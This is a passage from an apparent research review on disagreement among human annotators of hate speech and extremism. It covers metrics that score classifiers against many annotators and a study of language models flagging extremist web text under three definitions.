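Studies of hate speech are much larger than any available for extremism, and they show more clearly where annotators disagree. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) reanalyzed HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The labels were not unanimous for 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts.

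Much of this disagreement is about degree. Annotators split between hate speech and offensive on 405 (43%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, with no one choosing normal. On the other 57%, at least one annotator chose normal. Annotators disagreed on 68% of the posts whose final label was offensive, compared with 51% of those labeled hate speech and 36% of those labeled normal. Offensive is the middle category and borders both of the others, so it would probably attract the most disputes in any case.

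Annotators for HateXplain also highlighted the words that justified their label. For posts that split annotators between hate speech and offensive, Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of annotators by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had. This overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted identical words but chose different labels. It therefore seems unlikely that most annotators who disagreed had misread the post, although a careless annotator would also notice a slur. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to distinguish differences in annotators' thresholds from noise.

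A standard language model trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of disputed ones. Its overall accuracy of 69% hides that gap. An overall score could hide a similar gap for extremism labels, which have similar boundaries, such as the one between admiring a violent group and calling for violence.

### Who the annotators are

How people label a post depends partly on who they are. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely than others to rate random comments as toxic. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021), a study of 170 annotators, linked age and personality to how people label hate speech.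 There is less evidence on extremism, but Fernandez and colleagues report, as an initial result, that annotators from different parts of the world perceive radicalization differently.

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2022) compared how local people and social work students labeled 1,851 tweets with images for aggression. The tweets came from young people in the online network of a Chicago gang member. The two local annotators, one of them a violence-prevention worker, were not trained in what "aggression" meant, because the researchers wanted the annotators' own understanding of it. The two students had about two weeks of training. The local annotators saw aggression in 13% and 20% of the tweets, and the students in 3% and 5%. In about 95% of the disagreements between the two groups, the local annotators saw aggression and the students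 did not.

Some of this gap comes from what the local annotators knew. They could tell "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. Hand gestures made no significant difference to the students' labels. But Patton and colleagues also suggest that the two groups feared different mistakes. A missed threat could lead to the death of someone the local annotators knew, while the students may have been wary of stereotyping Black teenagers, and knowing more about hand signs would not settle which mistake is worse.

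The local annotators did not always flag more than the students. When a picture showed a joint and the groups disagreed about whether the tweet was about substance use, the students nearly always said it was. Expertise can also make people flag less. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports Waseem's finding that amateurs labeled more text as hate speech than experts did.

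Annotators hired from the affected community can supply missing knowledge, but they may still disagree. Chance and colleagues asked 21 Black, LGBTQ+ and women annotators about posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. The annotators hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21, even though they were fairly similar people. The groups were small, and the researchers recruited them through AI organizations.

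### Asking for a judgment or giving a rule

Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset builders should decide in advance whether to allow such differences. *Descriptive* annotation asks people for their own judgment, as a survey would. *Prescriptive* annotation gives them a detailed rule to apply whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying what people consider hateful needs descriptive labels, while a platform that wants a program to enforce its policy needs prescriptive ones.

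When labelers follow a prescriptive rule, a disagreement indicates that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and the evaluator should correct the label or the rule. In a descriptive dataset, a disagreement may be a finding about how opinions differ, or it may be a mistake. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset makers choose neither approach, so their labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one standard.

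In one experiment, three groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 tweets under different instructions. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. The short definition didn't improve agreement, so annotators may also have disagreed often in datasets where they worked from only a sentence or two.

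COUNTER mixes the two approaches. The contractor followed set guidelines, whereas Riabi and colleagues encouraged the two linguists to use their own judgment but added more detailed instructions along the way. COUNTER's kappas are low partly because of this difference, so they don't show how well the three people could have agreed if all had followed the same guidelines.

### How much of the disagreement is carelessness

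The differences between labels in these experiments could come only from careless crowdworkers and poor guidelines, or they could also reflect valid differences in judgment. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, assumes that people usually give their best judgment. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, in *VariErr NLI*, allow for both explanations and count a label as an error only if the annotator had an invalid reason for it.

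One way to test the skeptic's claim is to ask the same people twice. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), bilingual annotators labeled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labeled them again at least two weeks later, with half of the texts in translation. Among the 22 people who passed every attention check, pairs of annotators gave the same label 64.2% of the time, but people repeated their own earlier label only 74.5% of the time.

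Two people gave the same text different labels 35.8% of the time, and one person labeling the same text twice changed their label 25.5% of the time. If the annotators all had the same views and were only inconsistent, these two figures should be about equal. The gap of ten points roughly estimates how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. The rest, about seven tenths of the disagreement, would occur even if everyone had the same views.

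But even a conscientious annotator can label a borderline post differently on different days. *Consistency is Key* (2023), from the same research group, proposes a way to work out why labels differ. If annotators are consistent over time but differ from one another, the task is probably subjective. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the posts are probably ambiguous or the work is poor. When the group tried this out, two researchers sorted posts from an offensive-language dataset into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their agreement score was only 0.26, and their sorting did not explain the annotators' agreement rates.

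Annotators label more consistently when they have better working conditions and more context. Abercrombie and colleagues mention a study in which closely supervised experts labeled the same abusive language twice, and their two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of 0.89. The annotators of *MuSeD* (2025), a dataset for detecting sexism in Spanish videos, had a kappa of about 0.72 when they saw only the text and between 0.83 and 0.85 when they watched the video.

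Narrower questions also seem easier to agree on. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), kappa was 0.50 for the main hate speech labels in several languages and averaged 0.67 for whether hate was violent. De Kock and colleagues asked sociologists who study extremist forums whether a given word marks its user as a member of the group, and kappa was 0.76 for one forum and 0.79 for another. However, each sample had only 50 words, and judging a word is very different from judging a person.

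Expertise alone doesn't remove the disagreement. In *BiaSWE* (2025), two to four experts read each of the 450 Swedish posts. Every expert who read the post found hate speech in 172 cases (38%), and at least one did in 288 (64%). Either figure could be the share of the dataset labeled as hate speech, depending on the rule for combining the experts' labels.

### What higher agreement is worth

Training can raise agreement. In the Myanmar project that supplied the 99% example, annotators discussed their disagreements in feedback sessions, and agreement within pairs rose from 69% to 93% by the fourth round. Some of that increase may be real learning, but people who discuss their differences also tend to adopt the same labeling habits, good or bad.

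New annotators can learn a team's labeling habits. When one annotator left the project behind *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), the replacement practiced on tweets the others had already labeled until agreement reached its previous level. This keeps a dataset consistent, but it means the new annotator's agreement is not an independent check on the old labels. A newcomer can also label very differently from experienced annotators. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement among three annotators fell from 62% to 39% when a new person joined two experienced ones. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of the items, and the other two found it in 30% and 25%. The sample was small, and the figures don't show who was right.

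Patton's students are a clearer case of agreement without validity. They disagreed about aggression on only 5.7% of the tweets, while the local annotators disagreed on 13.4%. The students agreed mostly because they flagged so few tweets, and they had missed what the gestures meant. Patton and colleagues point out that more students would probably have missed it too.

Annotators on one team can also agree with each other and still disagree with another team's labels. *Explain the Flag* (2026) relabeled existing hate speech datasets, and its annotators reached an alpha of 0.74 in French. But their labels matched the original French labels poorly, apparently because the original dataset used a narrower definition. Abercrombie's 22 annotators labeled texts from a dataset whose two original annotators had reported almost perfect agreement. The majority vote of the 22 matched the original labels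 only 71.7% of the time.

Strict rules don't guarantee validity either. Visa reviewers told to count every Palestinian flag as support for Hamas would agree almost perfectly.

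## Scoring a classifier against many annotators instead of one

Suppose five annotators read a post and three call it extremist. A majority vote makes "extremist" the reference label, and a classifier that agrees gets as much credit as if the vote had been unanimous. If the evaluator had hired only three of the five, the majority would have chosen "extremist" in seven of the ten possible groups. Bonagiri and colleagues show that when a single vote decides the label of even one item, leaving out annotators at random can change how AI systems rank.

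*Perspectivism* is the view that differing labels can each be legitimate, so an evaluator should not just discard the minority's labels. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two forms. In the weak form, researchers collect labels from many annotators but still combine them into one, by vote or discussion. In the strong form, they keep all the labels when they train and test the classifier.

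The weak form is close to what careful dataset makers already do. One argument for going further is that a majority label may represent hardly anyone. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. In another study, on emotion recognition, participants agreed with the majority less than half the time on average.

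### Comparing shares of votes

The simplest way to score a classifier against several annotators is to keep the vote count and ignore who cast which vote. The input is the share of annotators who chose each label for a post, called a *soft label*, and the shares that the classifier predicts. For the post above, the soft label is 60% extremist and 40% not extremist. (A *hard label* is the single winner.)

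With *q* for the observed shares and *p* for the predicted ones, two common measures are

Manhattan distance = |*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …

cross-entropy = −(*q*₁ ln *p*₁ + *q*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

with one term for each label. The evaluator averages the result over all posts, and lower is better. The table below gives both measures for four predictions about the 3-to-2 post, with a threshold of 0.5 for the majority-vote column.

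| Predicted share for "extremist" | Majority-vote scoring | Manhattan distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | Correct | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | Correct | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | Correct | 0.8 | Infinite |

Majority-vote scoring gives the last three predictions equal credit. It also counts 0.4 as an error, even though it is closer to the annotators' split than 0.9 or 1.0.

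Average cross-entropy isn't comparable across datasets with different amounts of disagreement, because a perfect prediction scores 0.67 on this post but would score 0 on a unanimous one. A single prediction of 1.0 on a split post also makes the average infinite. The first two editions of Learning with Disagreements, a shared task in which teams compete to predict how annotators will differ, used cross-entropy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third edition replaced it with distances because earlier research had found cross-entropy counterintuitive.

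When the labels form a scale, such as the six steps of radicalization in COUNTER, Manhattan distance ignores how far apart the steps are. If every annotator picks step two, predicting step three and predicting step six both give a distance of 2. The *Wasserstein distance* multiplies each share that has to move by the number of steps it moves, which gives 1 for the first prediction and 4 for the second.

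A model that predicts 0.5 for every post can do well on these measures, even though it doesn't distinguish between posts. Its Manhattan distance on the 3-to-2 post is only 0.2, half that of a model that predicts 0.8. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) therefore also checks whether a model can tell contested items from unanimous ones and whether its probabilities match the vote shares, and a model that always predicts 0.5 fails both checks.

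### Scoring each annotator separately

A classifier can also predict the right split but be wrong about most of the annotators. Suppose annotators A, B and C are the three who said "extremist", and D and E are the other two. A model that predicts "extremist" for C, D and E and "not extremist" for A and B has a Manhattan distance of 0, but it is wrong about four of the five annotators.

To detect this, an evaluator can score the prediction for each annotator. For a yes-or-no label, the error rate on a post is

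(|*t*₁ − *p*₁| + |*t*₂ − *p*₂| + … + |*tₐ* − *pₐ*|) / *a*,

where *a* is the number of annotators, *t* is an annotator's label (1 or 0) and *p* is the prediction for that annotator. The model above has an error rate of 0.8. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer can't do better than 0.4 on this post.

*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models on pairs of a text and a person. It separates the annotators whose labels train the model from the "users" on whom the model is tested, because a deployed system mostly serves people whose labels it wasn't trained on. The model may be given a user's traits, such as age and nationality, or a few of that user's labels to learn from. Without either, it has no basis for predicting how that user's labels differ from anyone else's.

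The output is the usual precision, recall and F1, calculated over all pairs and then again by user, by text and by trait. The results can differ a lot. If a model is right about 90% of 900 labels from one user and 50% of 100 labels from another, it is right about 86% of the labels overall but only 70% when each user counts equally. The trait scores could show, for example, that an extremism classifier predicts Muslim users' labels worse than other people's, but not what to do about it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, points out that most fairness evaluations in this field describe differences between groups without a standard for which differences are acceptable.

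### Choosing whose verdict counts

Both methods so far leave open whose view should prevail. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make that an explicit choice. Their input is a dataset that records who gave each label, along with some facts about each annotator. The method then has four steps:

1. The person responsible for the classifier specifies a jury, such as twelve seats with six for women and six for men.
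2. A model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would label the new post.
3. The program draws many juries at random that fit the specification, and takes the majority vote of each (or the mean, if the labels are ratings).
4. The median jury's decision is the verdict. The program also gives the share of juries that decided otherwise.

The choice of jurors can change the verdict. Suppose the two annotators who did not call the post extremist speak its author's dialect, the other three don't, and the rest of the pool also splits by dialect. A jury that mirrors the five annotators would call the post extremist, but if dialect speakers held seven of twelve seats, only five jurors would vote for the label and the jury would reject it.

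Gordon and colleagues tested the method on about 108,000 social media comments that 17,280 annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to specify juries. On average, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times what the dataset implied, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times what it implied. These juries changed the classification of 14% of the comments. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts one rating for everyone.

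The jurors' votes are still predictions. Taking the median protects the verdict against mistakes about a few jurors, but, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, it works less well when the model makes the same mistake about most of them. If the model wrongly predicts how dialect speakers read a slogan, drawing more juries won't help. An evaluator who uses a jury's verdict as a reference label would do better to collect votes from real people, at least for a sample of posts.

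### Removing annotators' inconsistency with themselves

Some disagreement among annotators is only inconsistency, and a classifier shouldn't lose credit for failing to match a slip. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) try to remove this inconsistency by scoring a classifier against each annotator's *primary label*, the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item repeatedly.

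The input is a dataset in which some annotators labeled the same item twice. Let *f* be the probability that a label differs from the annotator's primary label, and *r* the share of repeated items on which people contradict themselves. With two possible labels, a contradiction means that exactly one of the two answers was a slip, so *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives

*f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

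The researchers calculate *f* separately for items with different levels of disagreement, since people waver more on borderline items. In a large dataset of comments labeled for toxicity, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on items that split about 6 to 4. That makes *f* about 17.6%. If *q* is the observed share for a label, the estimated share of primary labels is

(*q* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*).

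If annotators waver as often on the 3-to-2 post, the share who call it extremist rises from 60% to 0.424 / 0.648, or about 65%. A classifier that calls the post extremist then gets credit from about 65% of the annotators, whereas majority-vote scoring would give it full credit.

The researchers recompute precision or any other metric by drawing ten or more labels for each item from these adjusted shares and comparing the classifier's one decision with all of them. The table below gives the results for the toxicity dataset. *ROC AUC* is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The last row shows a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority's label.

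| | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real classifier, majority labels | 0.973 | 52.7% | 82.7% |
| Real classifier, adjusted labels | 0.726 | 51.4% | 49.9% |
| Perfect prediction of the majority, adjusted labels | 0.734 | 77.4% | 49.4% |

The real classifier's ROC AUC is almost as high as that of a classifier that perfectly matched the annotators' majority vote. Most of its drop from 0.973 therefore comes from disagreement among annotators, which a better model could not fix.

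Recall falls so far because the few "toxic" votes on comments that most annotators consider harmless add up. Suppose ten annotators label each of 100 comments, and 10 comments get eight "toxic" votes each while the other 90 get one each. That makes 80 "toxic" votes on the first group and 90 on the second. A classifier that flags only the first group matches 80 of the 170 votes, so its recall is 47%, though its precision is 80%. The same could easily happen with extremism, since most posts are harmless and a few annotators may be suspicious of many of them.

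A classifier that always predicted the majority's label would be right 62.6% of the time on the credibility of news articles and 79.5% on adult content. It would be right 99.7% of the time on the meaning of an ambiguous word, where people mostly agree. Gordon and colleagues suggest estimating this upper limit on accuracy from a small pilot before building a classifier, and about 1,000 items may be enough.

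The adjustment is only approximate. In a check on 577 comments that some annotators had labeled three or more times, it brought ROC AUC 35.5% closer to the value based on each person's most frequent label. It also assumes that an annotator who wavers between labels has one real opinion. Someone who finds both labels defensible might accept either decision, but the method counts one of them as an error.

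### What the latest comparisons found

In the 2025 shared task, 15 teams submitted predictions. The largest dataset had 18,778 Twitter and Reddit replies in nine languages that annotators had labeled as ironic or not. The best system's average Manhattan distance on these replies was 0.422, and the baseline, which predicted the most common split for every reply, scored 0.518. On a yes-or-no label, the distance is twice the gap between the predicted and observed shares, so the best system's predicted share was off by about 21 percentage points on average and the baseline's by 26.

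Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder still. The best system got 28.9% of the labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Systems did much better on two small datasets in which the same four people labeled every item and explained their choices. On one of these, the best system got 12.4% wrong, compared with 34.5% for the baseline.

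The competition's winning system learned mainly from annotators' earlier labels and gained almost nothing from their demographics, although another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. This is a reason to be cautious about juries chosen by demographic group. Leonardelli and colleagues note that every annotator in the test sets had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well any system predicts the labels of new annotators.

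The choice of metric can change which classifier ranks first. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, note that the top team under hard-label scoring in a 2023 sexism-detection competition ranked only 14th to 16th under soft-label scoring. In their own study, three native speakers of the relevant dialect labeled each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. Models trained on soft labels matched the annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. Their macro-F1 against the majority label hardly changed, so that score alone would not have revealed the trade-off.

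In a larger comparison, *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped annotators who tend to agree and trained models to predict each group's labels, using 40 datasets in 18 languages. They report better results than training on the majority vote or on each individual, but they scored all the methods against majority-vote labels. Their results are evidence that information about minorities helps a model predict the majority, but they provide little evidence about whether the model represents the minorities better.

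Language models seem to disagree with people more often on the same texts that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 models. In the studies where people agreed fairly well overall, the models' average agreement with a human annotator fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

It is much less clear that a model can stand in for a particular person. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave models the profiles, writing and dissertations of individual experts and asked them to answer as those experts would. The answers varied little between simulated experts and more between models from different companies. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that neither soft-label models nor models of individual annotators reliably identified the comments that annotators disagreed about. An evaluator might use disagreement among several companies'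 models to choose which posts need more human readers, but simulated annotators are a poor substitute for those readers.

### From shares to a decision

Cross-entropy and similar measures give the best possible score to a model that predicts exactly how annotators split on every item. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues object that a platform still has to remove a post or keep it, and many people may think it chose wrongly. Officials face the same problem when they decide whether to revoke a visa or put a person on a list, because somebody has to turn the predicted shares into a yes-or-no decision.

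One reply is that the shares matter whenever the rule isn't a simple majority. Suppose a ministry lists an account only if at least 80% of annotators would call its posts extremist. A prediction of 0.6 keeps the account off the list and a prediction of 1.0 puts it on, even though majority-vote scoring rated the two predictions equally good. This seems a good reason to measure the shares, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the shares don't determine whether the cutoff should be 50%, 80% or 95%. An evaluator needs one score for the predicted shares and another for the decisions made at the cutoff in use.

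The vote shares also mean less for some labels than for others. If five people understand a post and three of them consider its praise for a violent group extremist, 60% is a fair description of their opinions. But if they disagree about whether the post's author belongs to a gang, some of them may just be wrong, and the share who said yes doesn't measure the author's membership. Predicting their votes more accurately would not help anyone find out who is wrong.

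A second objection is that counting every annotator's view includes prejudiced ones. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats labeling as a problem of collective choice, describes soft labels as especially suitable where disagreement can be legitimate. Someone must then decide which disagreements are legitimate. Disagreement deconvolution removes only an annotator's own inconsistency, so it would keep the labels of someone who always flags Arabic religious phrases. If three of the five annotators on the 3-to-2 post shared that prejudice, the adjustment would raise their share from 60% to 65%.

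Perspectivists can reply that majority voting also counts prejudiced votes, and that it hides the other votes when the prejudiced are in the majority. Keeping each annotator's labels at least lets an evaluator see that one group flags religious phrases and another doesn't. Evaluators can also ask annotators for reasons and discard labels whose reasons are plainly mistaken, much as Weber-Genzel and colleagues do when they separate errors from legitimate variation. These replies are convincing arguments against unexamined majority votes, but they don't show that every consistent opinion deserves weight, and an evaluator who discards some labels has to defend that choice.

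Whoever runs the system still chooses the jury, though the method makes that choice visible. Gordon, Patel and colleagues say their method is progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor", but a police department could fill all twelve seats with officers and truthfully report that a jury had approved its gang labels.

### People who are not in the pool

All these methods can count only the people who labeled something, and those people rarely include anyone the classifier labels. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues warn that unrepresentative annotators may distort their adjusted scores more than ordinary scores, because aggregation can mask some of the differences between groups. In PersEval, the system tries to match its users' judgments, but those users need not be the people it labels.

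The jury system doesn't let users choose a group with too few annotators to draw from, which sensibly guards against inventing that group's opinions. But its toxicity dataset recorded traits such as race, age, politics and whether religion mattered to the annotator, not whether a platform had ever suspended them or the police had ever put them on a list. Users would need to collect new data before they could reserve a jury seat for someone with either experience.

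People on the list and officers who use it both have an interest in the result, so neither group's votes are neutral evidence, yet officers' labels often become the reference labels. People on the list may also know what a phrase or hand sign means locally, as Patton's Chicago annotators did. If all five annotators are outsiders who misread a local joke as a threat, the soft label is 100% threat, and a classifier that repeats their mistake has a Manhattan distance of 0 from that label.

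## The same classifier under different definitions of extremism

A language model can classify documents by a definition written into its instructions, so researchers can change the definition, keep the model and the documents the same, and count how many decisions change. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) did this with three definitions of extremism. They wanted to know how much extremist text language models are trained on, so they searched Dolma, an open training collection of about 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English, mostly from the web.

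### Three definitions

The UK government defines extremism as promoting an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance". The ideology must aim to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to undermine or replace liberal democracy, or to create an environment in which others can do so. The other two definitions include nothing like this last aim, which covers people who only make extremism easier for others.

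J. M. Berger's *Extremism* (2018) defines extremism as the belief that an in-group's success or survival can never be separated from the need for hostile action against an out-group. Hostile action can range from verbal attacks to genocide. This definition doesn't mention democracy, so it could apply to a feud between two sects in a dictatorship.

The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid defines extremism, for democratic societies, as political expression that the moderate mainstream does not accept. Unlike the other definitions, his depends on what the mainstream accepts. He also lists many typical traits, such as being fanatical, authoritarian and willing to use any means.

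Suppose a manifesto calls for army officers to replace elected politicians but attacks no particular group. Schmid's definition would probably cover it and Berger's would not. Under the UK definition, the label depends on whether the reader thinks its ideology is based on violence, hatred or intolerance.

Nikolaev and Mattheis date the UK text to 2014, but the wording comes from the UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*, published on March 14, 2024. The official definition in 2014 was quite different. A later version of it, quoted by the law firm Withers in *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes* (2024), centers on "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values" and also counts calls for the death of British soldiers as extremist. The 2024 definition is still in use. In a March 2026 answer, published by Parallel Parliament as *Radicalism* (2026), a minister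 said the government is embedding it across departments.

The models received only the opening sentence of the UK definition, which is a bigger problem than the date. The UK government calls the context that follows "an essential part of the definition". This context excludes lawful protest and merely holding a belief, and it limits "intolerance" to active repression, not strong dislike. Under it, officials should first look for the person's intention and, if that is unclear, for a pattern of behavior, typically three or more instances within six months. Nikolaev and Mattheis gave the models none of this context and told them to ignore the source and author of each document. Even with the full context, a classifier that reads one document at a time usually couldn't have looked for a pattern.

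### How many decisions changed

The researchers drew 200,000 documents at random from Dolma. Four open language models classified each document as meeting or not meeting each definition. The models also received a *union prompt*, which contained all three definitions and asked whether the document met any of them. This checked the models' consistency, since a model that flags a document under one definition should also flag it under the union prompt. GPT-4o mini then used the union prompt to recheck every flagged document. The table gives the number of flagged documents, with the number GPT-4o mini confirmed in brackets.

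| | Berger | Schmid | UK | Union prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

Gemma flagged 246 documents under the UK definition or Schmid's, and 154 of them (63%) under both. It flagged 343 under the UK definition or Berger's, and 153 of them (45%) under both, so more than half would get a different label if one definition replaced the other. An overall agreement figure would hide this difference, because Gemma flagged almost nothing under either definition and its decisions are therefore identical for 99.9% of all 200,000 documents.

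The definitions probably don't account for all of these differences. Gemma's decisions under the UK and Berger definitions differ on 190 documents. GPT-4o mini rejected 120 of those under all three definitions, compared with 25 of the 153 that Gemma flagged under both the UK and Berger definitions. Gemma also rejected, under the union prompt, 69 of the 301 documents it flagged under Berger's definition, although the union prompt includes that definition. Nikolaev and Mattheis don't report running the same prompt twice, so it is hard to know how many decisions would have changed even if the definition had stayed the same.

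After GPT-4o mini's check, the overlap rises to 78% between the UK definition and Schmid's, and to 65% between the UK definition and Berger's. Nikolaev and Mattheis describe the UK definition and Schmid's as almost equivalent in practice. That seems a little strong, since 37 of the 172 confirmed documents have different labels under the two definitions.

The choice of model affected the number of flagged documents more than the choice of definition did. Under the UK definition, the number ranges from 195 with Gemma to 587 with Llama, a factor of three, whereas Gemma's count varies by a factor of at most 1.5 across definitions. Nikolaev and Mattheis consider Llama unreliable, partly because it flagged fewer documents under the union prompt than under Berger's definition alone. Without Llama, the UK range is still 195 to 519. It is also unclear which definition is broadest, because Berger's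 produces the most flags with Gemma and the fewest with Qwen 2.5.

Nikolaev and Mattheis recommend Qwen 3.5 as the best balance of precision and consistency. According to their own counts, its single-definition results differ from its union results by about 10% on average, close to Gemma's 11%. They report the difference as only 3%, but in their counts that is the figure for Qwen 2.5.

### One expert and 30 documents

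These counts don't measure accuracy, because nobody had labeled the 200,000 documents. As a partial check, Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read ten documents that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed for each definition.

| Mattheis's reading | UK | Berger | Schmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Hate speech without extremist narratives | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| News report | 1 | 2 | 1 |
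| Unclear without local context | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Only 10 of the 30 documents were extremist, even though two models had agreed on all 30. One of the other 20 was a text opposing extremism.

The UK definition appears to do best, but ten documents are far too few to establish that. A result of 5 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81%. Even if the UK definition and Berger's were equally precise, samples of this size would differ by three or more documents about a quarter of the time. Also, only one expert read the documents, so we can't calculate how often another would have agreed.

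Mattheis also didn't use the three definitions to judge the documents. A text counted as extremist if it contained known extremist narratives, promoted extremist figures or repeated extremist conspiracy theories. Hate speech alone didn't count, and Torregrosa and colleagues likewise treat it as a separate concept that often appears in extremist discourse. But Berger's definition includes verbal attacks on an out-group, so some of the four hateful texts may satisfy it. If hate speech counts as extremist, the scores become 5 for the UK definition, 6 for Berger's and 5 for Schmid's, and the UK definition loses its apparent advantage. The scores therefore measure how well each prompt finds what Mattheis considers extremist. To check whether Gemma applied each definition correctly, someone would have to label the same documents under all three.

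Nikolaev and Mattheis could not estimate how many extremist documents the models had missed. They had no practical way to recheck everything the models had discarded, and they thought a small random sample would help little because extremist documents are so rare. They estimate that the 200,000 documents include about 100 with extremist narratives or hate speech. If the models had missed another 100, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen discarded documents would have a 60% chance of finding none of them. The expert check was a *selective review*, meaning it covered only documents the system had flagged, so it can provide a rough estimate of precision but not of recall.

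This limits what the sample can show about the kinds of extremism in Dolma. None of the 30 documents contained jihadist narratives. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may remove such content more strictly because it is tied to banned organizations, or that Dolma's sources happened to contain little of it. The models could also have missed it.

### Datasets that share a label

Most classifiers built before the recent language models learned a category from labeled examples, and many newer ones still do. Researchers often test such a classifier on a second dataset that uses the same label but may define it differently. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) examined six widely used English hate speech datasets. By their reading, two of the definitions exclude dominant groups as possible targets, two include them and two leave the question open. A sentence like "white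 men are trash" can therefore count as hate speech under one dataset's definition but not under another's.

Khurana and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on HateCheck, a collection of simple test sentences. They adjusted the correct answers to fit each dataset's definition, so a model that had learned its definition should have done well. The models still did much worse than on the original test posts. For example, models trained on a dataset whose definition covers dominant groups often missed hate against those groups. A model can evidently score well on its own dataset without learning the dataset's definition.

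A classifier may do badly on a second dataset because the two datasets define extremism differently, because it never learned the first definition, or because the posts differ in topic and slang. In Riabi's experiment on COUNTER, only the labels changed, so differences in the posts can't explain the 15-point drop in the model's score.

In *FASCIST-O-METER*, Garrido Veliz, Semmann and colleagues report an F1 of up to 0.87 for detecting neo-fascist posts on two far-right forums. Their category, designed for the United States, combines ultranationalism, a glorified past, hostility to minorities and militarism. It overlaps with extremism but leaves out jihadists, so the 0.87 is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect extremism in general. The category is also disputed. Garrido Veliz and colleagues describe Donald Trump's platform as a model example of neo-fascism, and annotators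 who disagree would probably label some posts differently.

Mismatched definitions may not be the main obstacle, because giving a language model the right definition does not always help. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three small models on three hate speech datasets, comparing each dataset's own definition with several written for the study and with no definition. The dataset's own definition gave the best result in only one of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and a more detailed definition later beat it there too. On HateCheck, Llama 3 had a macro-F1 of 85 without a definition and 77 with HateCheck's own. The model may have seen HateCheck during training, which would inflate the first figure.

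Specific wording did reduce some kinds of error, however. HateCheck includes harmless sentences that are easy to mistake for hate speech, and one model, Mistral, got 35% of them wrong. When Melis and colleagues added an exception for content that is offensive but not hateful, Mistral's error rate on these sentences fell to 23%.

### Classifiers that take a policy as input

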